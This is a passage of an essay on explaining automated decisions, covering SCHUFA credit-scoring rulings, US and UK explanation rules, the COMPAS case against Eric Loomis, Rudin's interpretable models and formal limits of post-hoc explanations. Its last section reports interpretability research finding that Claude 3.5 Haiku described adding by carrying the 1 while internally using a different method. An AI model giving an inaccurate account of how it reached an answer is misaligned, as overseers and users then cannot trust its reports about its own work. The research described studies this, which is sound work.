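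For years, credit agencies could avoid this by saying that they only supplied information and that their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, made this argument in the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors or their weights. If the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

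The judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. In Richard de la Tour's summary of the ruling, an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's probability of paying and a third party "draws strongly" on that figure in granting, refusing or ending a contract. This reading is sensible because the person at the end of the process may do little more than pass the score on. It also makes an agency's duty depend partly on how other companies use its scores.

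The judges in CK's case did not discuss whether losing a phone contract of €10 a month is significant, since the question they answered assumed that Article 22 applied. The case therefore doesn't show that the significance condition is easy to meet. A better reason to take it seriously is that, as Richard de la Tour notes in his opinion, credit data can keep people from making the contracts they need for everyday life. The assessment that led to CK being refused a phone contract could also keep her from getting a flat or an electricity supplier, so the stakes include every contract that depends on it.

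Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, has since taken the condition more literally. In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. A court in Dresden ruled for them in 2025 and ordered SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted the main factors. On 21 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof overturned those rulings because nobody had established whether the scores had harmed the four people, and it sent the cases back to Dresden to find out.

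It also made harm much easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that a person need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company turned her down at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. This helps rejected customers because they cannot see how the company made its decision. The commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts") calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule, under which people may assume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal follows it as promptly as thunder follows lightning.

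The commentary welcomes that part of the ruling and attacks the rest. People who want to know how SCHUFA rates them before they apply for anything get no explanation of the weights, and the writer thinks this removes a means of democratic control over scoring. The objection is strong, because a person who finds an error before applying for a flat may still get the flat. But the GDPR ties the right to decisions that significantly affect someone, so the German judges had little room to drop that condition. The legislature has more room, and from 20 November 2026 a new German law obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculation methods transparently. Reuters reports that people can claim this whether or not a score has harmed them.

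### What a good answer contains

OQ's own case shows the standard in practice. It went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, OQ had applied for a loan of €5,000 in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, calculated with a model made specially for that lender, and the lender classed this as "significantly increased to high risk". She had no record of missed payments. Most people would think 85.96 per cent was a fairly good mark, so the number needed explaining even though it was correct.

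The Wiesbaden judges held that SCHUFA must tell her:

- which of her data it used, and whether they included anything about her neighbourhood
- why those data help to predict whether someone will repay
- how the factors rank by influence on her score, starting with the strongest
- how changes in individual data would have altered the result
- why a score of 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may keep secret its formula and the groups of people it compared OQ with. The list still gives her much more than the single counterfactual that might have satisfied the CJEU. Asking why a factor predicts repayment resembles Zednik's advice to look at the world in which a model learned, and the answer gives her grounds to object if the connection is weak. But the ranking, like the loan applicant's, depends on the comparison chosen. Without knowing the comparison groups, OQ may be unable to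 tell whether another choice would have put a different factor at the top.

Other courts have taken a similar view. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 must explain the scoring procedures it actually applied. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's 2023 letters inadequate. According to Berliner Zeitung, the letters consisted of tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, with a reference to further information online.

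### American reasons and British types

US credit law is narrower, but applicants have to meet fewer conditions to get an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. She doesn't have to show that the refusal affected her significantly, and the rule applies whether a person or a program decided. The regulation expressly rules out the answer that she failed to reach a qualifying score, such as "because your score was below 5", which Buijsman's criteria had trouble excluding.

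The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick its reasons for a refusal. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so a letter may cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

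The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, warned lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. Lenders would have to give specific reasons even if the Bureau withdrew both circulars, because the regulation itself requires them.

An American applicant can therefore receive a quick and faithful letter and still learn little from it. If it cites only her length of residence, she knows what to dispute, but not how much longer she would have needed to live there to be approved. A European explanation that follows the CJEU's suggestion would include that information, though she might have to sue to get it.

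The UK's Information Commissioner takes the widest view. Applied to CK's refusal, the six types of explanation in the regulator's guidance would look roughly like this:

| Type | What CK would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why she received a low score, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who built and ran the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about her went into the score, and where it came from |
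| Fairness | What the company did to prevent bias, and whether it treated her like similar customers |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the scores are |
| Impact | How the company considered what a low score does to people |

Responsibility may look the least like an explanation, but people with bad scores have often had trouble finding anyone who will answer them. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* describes how, for decades, German banks referred customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that the decision was the bank's. For someone in that position, a name may be the most useful thing in the letter. But a company could fill five rows of the table with reassuring material and say almost nothing under "rationale". The CJEU's test protects better against that, because it depends on whether the person can understand and contest the decision.

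### Is it enough to contest a decision?

Langenbucher and Bauer ask, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, whether the ruling enhances transparency. The Austrian expert would presumably have doubted that it does. According to the expert's report, CK could understand her profile, and so contest it, only if she had the formula and knew how the company had valued each input.

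Whether the expert was right depends on what the applicant wants to contest. If the company had the wrong address for her, she can find that out from a copy of her data, which another part of Article 15 guarantees. If she thinks it unfair to count her address at all, she needs to know that it counted and roughly how much, which a ranked list of factors would show. But if she suspects that the company misapplied its method, or used a different method from the one it described, a plain-language summary won't help, because she would have to redo the calculation to check.

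CK had good reason for that suspicion, since the company's information showed good credit and its assessment showed bad credit. Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for her to verify that the result followed from the method, yet he thought she need not receive the algorithm. It is hard to see how most people could verify the result without it. The judges did not explicitly adopt his test, but they held that if the two results really did differ, the company must explain the procedure that led to the one it actually used. This helps CK, who already knows about the discrepancy. Someone who received a false but consistent explanation would have no reason to go to court, and an authority that could check the formula might never hear of her.

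One remedy is to use a score that people can calculate for themselves. SCHUFA introduced one on 17 March 2026. dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* describes a score from 100 to 999, with points awarded on twelve criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and any missed payments. PPC Land reports that the older system could draw on more than 250 factors. Anyone who knows her own data can now add up the points and catch an error in the sum, which CK could not do. But SCHUFA will keep using some of its old scores until the end of 2028. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that from 20 November 2026 people who ask about these scores will learn which data SCHUFA used, which criteria weighed most and how good the forecasts are.

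The new score has not ended the complaints. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026*, a press release from a credit-information website, summarises accounts that Germany's federation of consumer organisations collected from customers between March and May 2026. Some people reported that their scores had fallen although their finances had not changed, and that SCHUFA gave no specific reason when they asked. The federation did not measure how common such cases are. One man knew what he wanted to contest, because SCHUFA had the age of his home address wrong. He said it would correct the entry only if he supplied an official proof of residence, which he would have to pay for. From 20 November the new law bars address data from such scores, but the text does not make clear whether the age of an address counts as address data.

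## A criminal risk score: approximate explanations or a model people can read

SCHUFA's customers can now add up their own scores, but Eric Loomis could not do the same with the score that a judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, cited when sending him to prison. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment.

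The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

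### What Loomis could not find out

Loomis knew his own record and what he had told the interviewer, but not how COMPAS turned that information into scores. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer called the algorithm a trade secret, refused to disclose it, and said he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge knew little more. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court could not tell whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

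That is a serious gap, because a COMPAS score is a comparison. It predicts how people with a similar history tend to behave, and according to the background report, it does not give the likelihood that a particular person will reoffend. "High risk" therefore means high relative to some group, and nobody in the courtroom knew which group Northpointe had chosen. Unlike the loan applicant, who had too many comparisons to choose from, Loomis was not told which one was used to score him.

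Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy, it denied him an individualized sentence, and it took his gender into account. All seven justices ruled against him. They held that judges may consider COMPAS within certain limits, and that the sentencing judge had done nothing wrong, because other factors independently supported his decision. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices still noted concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race and about Wisconsin not having tested the software on its own population. On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

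The ruling was that the missing explanation did no harm because the score supposedly made no difference. That is hard to accept, because the judge had seen three high scores before he decided, and no one, including him, can be sure what he would have done without them. The court had no need of scores that added nothing, and Loomis had good reason to want to challenge them if they made the judge more confident.

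### Rudin's argument

COMPAS is a central example for Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, who thinks that courts, banks and hospitals should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that people can read. By an "explanation" she means a simpler stand-in model, like the surrogates that Páez recommends. Her argument goes roughly like this:

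1. If the simpler model matched the original for every possible input, nobody would need the original. They could use the simpler model instead.
2. So whenever people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong about it somewhere.
3. Someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones, so she can trust neither the explanation nor the original.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that predicts as well as the black box.
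5. They should therefore use the interpretable model, which is its own explanation.

The third step is the weakest. Rudin says that one cannot trust explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect, but people sensibly rely on imperfect sources when they know where the errors lie. An explanation of COMPAS that failed only for defendants over 60 would be reliable for a man of 30 if he knew about that limit. But most approximate explanations come without that information.

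The first step is also complicated because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is ProPublica's accusation that COMPAS was racially biased. In her account, the journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She thinks this was a mistake, because COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

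For example, suppose a scoring rule gives 9 points to anyone under 25 and 3 points to everyone else, and ignores which of two groups people belong to. A journalist who has the scores but not the rule fits a straight-line formula to four people's scores: *score = 12 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for members of group A*.

| Person | Group | Age | Real score | Journalist's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 9 | 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 |
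| 2 | A | 40 | 3 | 12 − 12 + 3 = 3 |
| 3 | B | 30 | 3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| 4 | B | 30 | 3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |

The formula reproduces every score in the data, but it wrongly implies that belonging to group A adds three points. The journalist would discover the error only by finding a 30-year-old in group A, for whom the formula gives 6 and the rule gives 3. Matching the rule for every person in a dataset is therefore a much weaker requirement than matching it for every possible input.

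Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's analysis may still be valid as a summary of how the scores differ between groups, and a score that disadvantages one group more than others can be unjust even if race is not an input. The Wisconsin justices cited the analysis only for concerns about correlation, which Rudin's criticism does not refute. But neither Rudin nor ProPublica can show whether COMPAS uses race, because Northpointe will not let them examine the model.

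### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's fourth step depends on evidence about accuracy. Her main exhibit is a model that an algorithm called CORELS, which Elaine Angelino and colleagues developed, learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model fits into four lines:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
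- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by minimising the following quantity over all possible rule lists:

*share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is added only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin reports that, on those data, the list has similar rates of correct and false predictions to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018 with a formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions.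 It was right about 67 per cent of the time on the Florida data, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS. A judge ought to know, before citing a prediction from either one, that about a third of them were wrong.

These old results from a single county are limited evidence about machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it with a short rule list doesn't show that such a list can match the best neural network. Rudin cites better evidence for that comparison, from work in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting many kinds of reoffending. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading the models to find false assumptions about the data and correcting them.

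How often simple models match the accuracy of complex ones seems to depend mainly on the kind of data. Rudin limits her claim largely to tables whose columns mean something, like age or number of arrests. Neural networks have a large advantage on images, and there she argues only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. She also says that in her work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is broad, but it is only one researcher's. For predicting reoffending, though, a model that a defendant can read can be as accurate as COMPAS.

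A short model also leaves less room for mistakes in the data. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of surveys with 130 entries will contain one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. In a talk, Rudin (2021) gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, whom New York denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. With a short model, anyone can check whether a man has three prior offences or four, and see whether the difference would change the prediction.

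Readable rules also make it harder to overlook what is objectionable about them. Under the first rule, a man of 20 who has never committed an offence can expect a prediction of arrest, while his twin sister cannot. Loomis had to argue about the role of gender in a model he couldn't see. With the rule list, he could have quoted the line. (Rudin lists gender as optional, so a court that objected might be able to drop it.)

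### Why courts still buy black boxes

Rudin thinks COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if Northpointe published the model. This is hard to reconcile with her remark that people can handle only about seven things at once, since COMPAS has more than 130 factors. But Loomis's main obstacle was the secrecy that Burrell described, and disclosure would have helped him more than any approximation could.

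She attributes the secrecy to money. A company can license a proprietary score, but hardly anyone would pay for three rules about age and prior offences. The company also loses nothing when a mistaken score keeps someone in prison. Sellers reply that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. This is a weak defence of a reoffending score, because a defendant cannot change his age or his past convictions, and the court should welcome it if he improves his score by finding a job or giving up drugs.

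She suggests two possible laws. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The weaker law looks easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence courts need to apply the stronger one. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population, so it could not have said whether three rules would do as well there. The philosopher Scott Robbins goes further than either law. He thinks that decisions requiring an explanation should not use machine learning at all, which would exclude even the rule list, since it was produced by machine learning.

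### When an approximate explanation is informative

Rudin shows that an approximate explanation must be wrong somewhere, but not how much someone can learn from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this question mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what a local explanation, which concerns a single person's result, adds to what that person already knew.

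Let *F* be the set of all the models that could be in use, given what the person knows. She learns the result for her own case, *x₀*, and crosses out every model in *F* that would have given a different one. Call the remaining set *F*(predict). Then she receives the explanation and crosses out every model for which that explanation would be false, which leaves *F*(explain). The explanation is *non-trivial* if it eliminated at least one model. It is *informative* if the remaining set is also less complex:

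*R(F(explain)) < R(F(predict))*

Here *R* is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. To compute it, one picks *n* people at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin flip, and measures how closely the best model in the set can match those labels. The complexity is the average match over many repetitions. If the set can match coin flips as well after the explanation as before, the explanation has not helped her predict how the model treats anyone else.

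This definition handles the answer "Because your score was below 5," which gave Buijsman's criteria trouble. The answer is perfectly faithful, but anyone who has seen her result already knows it, so it rules nothing out and counts as trivial.

Suppose a lawyer learns that Loomis would have received a medium score with two fewer arrests. If COMPAS could be any decision tree, however deep, this is not informative, because the lawyer knows the results for only two people, the real Loomis and the imaginary one. A deep enough tree can fit both and still score everyone else in any way. It could give a high score to a man with three fewer arrests. But suppose the lawyer knows that the tree has at most three levels, and so can sort people into at most eight groups. Fitting the imaginary Loomis takes up one of those groups, which limits how the tree can score other people, so the explanation is informative.

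Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other popular methods:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs | Any smooth function | The slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP: a contribution for each input | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual: some case with a different result | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
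| Anchor: a rule that holds for most similar cases | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |

The proofs assume numerical data and perfect calculation, so faster computers won't help. They also don't assume that anyone is cheating, so a developer who honestly explains her own complex model to herself runs into the same limit. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more explanations of the same kind doesn't help either if each one is uninformative.

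The paper's title is stronger than its theorems. If a company could guarantee that its counterfactual is the *closest* case with a different result, the explanation would be informative even for very complex models, since everyone closer to the defendant must get the same result as he did. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The paper also uses "informative" in a narrow sense. The lawyer in the example learns something true about one imaginary defendant, which may be of some use, but the explanation doesn't count as informative because she cannot generalise from it. Günther and colleagues chose this standard to judge methods of explanation, not single explanations, but their remark that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from these explanations is too strong.

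They conclude that local explanations are unsuitable for audits unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. This bears on the question that the CJEU left open in CK's case. A credit agency that runs a complex model and sends a customer one counterfactual has told her about only one change in her data, so it has not really told her the extent to which a change would have altered the result.

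The results also suggest a compromise for companies with trade secrets. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what people already know, so Northpointe could make explanations of its COMPAS scores more useful by disclosing general facts about the system, for example that no single factor can move a score by more than one point, without publishing the formula. It is still unclear how simple a model has to be. Günther and colleagues mention that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose outputs change only gradually, so a powerful model may still be "simple" in the mathematical sense. But they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

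### Explanation cards

Four of the same researchers, with others, have since proposed a remedy. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* recommends that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card setting out which conclusions people may draw from it. Their example is a loan applicant with no savings, whom a model trained on German credit data has turned down. The counterfactual advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds three kinds of information:

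- The advice still works if she saves more than 100 marks, but not necessarily if she opens a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference, while a new job or another dependant might.
- The bank refuses similar applicants under 26.5 for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

With this information, a counterfactual covers a region of cases rather than a single point, which makes it informative in the mathematical sense. The information also answers the objection to Rudin's third step, because the applicant learns where she can rely on the explanation.

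A second card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. When she plots the SHAP contribution of age for 50 similar patients, it may rise steadily with age even if being older doesn't raise a patient's predicted risk. In one of the paper's examples, raising a patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers his predicted risk, because the contributions of his other characteristics change too. The card adds a band to the plot showing how much the prediction actually changes. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to conclude from a rising plot that the model predicts higher risk for older patients.

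The researchers think the cards could help developers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. From 2 December 2027, that article will require many high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The researchers have not yet tested the cards on users, so nobody knows whether the cards would help applicants or doctors draw better conclusions.

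The model in the loan example is a decision tree, so Rudin could fairly ask why the bank doesn't just show the applicant the tree, or at least the branch that led to her refusal. Cards are more valuable for models that nobody can read, but an explanation of such a model may hold only in a tiny region. An accurate card would then have to include a warning that the explanation is nearly useless, which is still better than letting someone rely on the explanation. A defendant in Loomis's position would also have to trust Northpointe to fill in the card correctly. Unlike a bare list of factors, however, a card contains claims that a court's expert could test by running made-up defendants through the software.

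### Explanations as idealisations

Some critics have a more basic objection to approximate explanations, which they regard as rationalisations, like the reasons people invent afterwards to make a choice look sensible. Babic and others say these explanations provide "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Will Fleisher sets out the strongest form of the objection. The simple model does not compute the same function as the original, and it sometimes gives different answers. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding, so approximate explanations don't provide much understanding.

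Fleisher accepts that approximate explanations have both faults but denies that this prevents understanding. Scientists often use models with the same faults. The ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules never attracted one another and took up almost no space. No such gas exists, and a more complicated equation gives better predictions, but students who learn the law still understand gases better than before. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which an infinite number of bats reproduce asexually. They need these false assumptions to separate the effect of returning favours from the other influences on the bats.

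Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME, one of the tools mentioned earlier, idealises in the same way. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the original model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that are most like the real application. He finds three benefits in the result that good scientific models also have:

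- It is simple enough for people to follow.
- It sets minor influences to zero, which signals that they hardly matter here.
- It leaves out real but distracting influences so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about, such as those an applicant could change.

This doesn't prove that a particular explanation is good, because a mistake can also make a model simpler. Fleisher says people should judge approximate explanations as they judge scientific models, by how well they predict and fit the evidence. He admits that many current ones may fail. LIME and SHAP often rank different factors as most important in the same decision, and a dishonest company can manipulate both. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents approximate explanations from providing understanding.

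That claim seems right. It defeats the rationalisation objection as he states it, and it is compatible with most of what Rudin says. If COMPAS ignores race, ProPublica's simple formula misidentified what makes a difference to the scores, and Fleisher would call that a distortion rather than an idealisation.

### Contesting a sentence

The comparison with science works less well for someone in Loomis's position. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, and they can measure a gas to see whether it has. Loomis could not have known where an approximation of COMPAS broke down, and he could not run the software on other defendants to find out, so he had no means of telling an idealisation from a mistake. An explanation card could state where the approximation breaks down, and an independent expert with access to the software could run the tests.

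Loomis would also have had less tolerance for exceptions. A biologist can accept a few bats that don't fit her model, because she wants to understand bats in general. Similarly, a legislator deciding whether judges should use COMPAS could learn a lot from an approximation that is right about 95 per cent of defendants. But Loomis needed to know about his own case, and he might have been among the other 5 per cent.

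Even the benefits that Fleisher lists can be drawbacks in court. Setting minor influences to zero helps a reader who wants the main pattern. But suppose a clerk makes four small errors in a defendant's survey, which together raise his score from 7 to 8. A list of the five most important factors might include none of these errors. A printout of every answer and how much it contributed to the score would help the defendant more.

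Fleisher's own account points to a stricter standard. He thinks institutions owe people the moral reasons for how they are treated, and that these must be the actual reasons for the decision. By that standard, a court that relies on a risk score must tell the defendant which factors actually raised it. An approximation may identify those factors correctly, but the court can be sure of that only by checking it against the original model.

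Approximate explanations are still useful in such cases as grounds for further questions. If one suggests that a defendant's neighbourhood raised his score, his lawyer has a reason to demand that the court examine the real model, even if the suggestion is uncertain. ProPublica's analysis could have served that purpose too. But the court should not rely on the approximation to uphold the sentence.

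With Rudin's rule list, the lawyer could skip this stage, because she could see exactly why the model predicted an arrest. She would then have to argue that the behavior of other people with similar records is a poor reason to lock up her client. A better explanation of the model does not settle that argument. The warning attached to Loomis's scores already supported her side, but the judge cited the scores anyway.

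## A language model adding two numbers: its own account and its internal workings

Unlike COMPAS, a language model can reply in plain English when someone asks how it reached an answer, but the reply may have little to do with what happened inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that answer, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

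*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out only its last digit. The estimate was about 92 and the last digit was 5, which together give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

### Tracing the sum

A language model passes text through layers of simple units called neurons. Most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks, so a reader can learn very little from a list of the active ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second, more readable network to imitate what the neurons do. Its units are called features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only about 235 are active for any one word or piece of a word. The training penalises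 using many features at once, and features that are rarely active often stand for something a person can recognise, such as a city or a rhyme.

The researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. They could be more thorough with arithmetic, so they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size shows up as a diagonal band on the plot, and a feature for last digits as a regular grid.

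They then worked out how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. In the imitation network, this is a multiplication:

*influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t*

The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total is high enough. Tracing the strongest influences back from the answer produces a diagram, which the researchers call an attribution graph. The full graph is far too large to read. Software removes the weaker parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. People then group similar features by hand and name the groups. For 36 + 59, the main groups form two pathways:

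| Pathway | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The intermediate steps work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs them because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of numbers adding up to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so if the total input exceeds the threshold for both correct pairs, it must also exceed it for at least one of the incorrect pairs. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. An extra step that detects particular combinations avoids this problem.

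### Interfering with the calculation

The attribution graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in Claude itself and observed the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98. The rough estimate was mostly unaffected, so the answer stayed in the nineties. The new last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18, as though the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 = 12 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt". Both times, the tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate pathways produce them. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted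 the estimate but not the last-digit pathway.

The same features are also active in texts that aren't about arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The explanation therefore covers much more than one sum, which makes it deeper by Buijsman's criteria.

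Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons rather than features, also found that language models add by combining several rough rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a method that works more like a set of clock faces. On a dial with ten positions, for example, 36 points to 6, and adding 59 turns the hand to 5. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are essentially precise and imprecise versions of this method, though some features, such as those for sums that begin with a 9, do not fit the clock description. They add that their way of dividing up the calculation is not guaranteed to be the simplest. There may therefore be more than one good account of the model's internal workings.

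Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish cases that had worked. Even in those cases, they recovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that a person needs a few hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. The imitation is also imperfect. If the researchers make the same change in both networks, the effects are fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grow with each further layer.

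Some of these gaps are getting smaller. The original method did not explain attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words it draws on at each point. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to include it. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the technique, and Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, has published their results.

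### Which account is the explanation?

As far as anyone has been able to trace, the model did not get its answer by carrying the 1, as its reply claimed. The researchers also traced the conversation in which they asked the question, and found the same features producing 95 there. They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but develops its method of adding during training without an example of that method to copy. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, makes a similar point about models' written reasoning, which resembles what a tutor would say to a student.

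People often want the answer a tutor would give. Carrying the 1 is a good way to justify the answer 95, because anyone who follows the steps can see that it is correct. A pupil who asks a chatbot about her homework would learn less from hearing that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5. But she would be wrong to think the tutor's answer showed her how the model works, and an engineer who relied on it would make a worse mistake.

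Buijsman's definition does not handle this distinction well. The schoolbook method gives the right output for every sum the model gets right, so it qualifies as an explanation of the model's answers, even though the model used another method. That may be acceptable for a user who wants to predict the model's answers.

The two accounts predict different errors. A person who forgets to carry will write 85. A network that gets the last digit right but overestimates the size of the sum might answer 105, which a forgotten carry could not produce. An engineer trying to prevent such errors therefore needs the internal account, as would an auditor checking whether the model will still add correctly with unfamiliar numbers.

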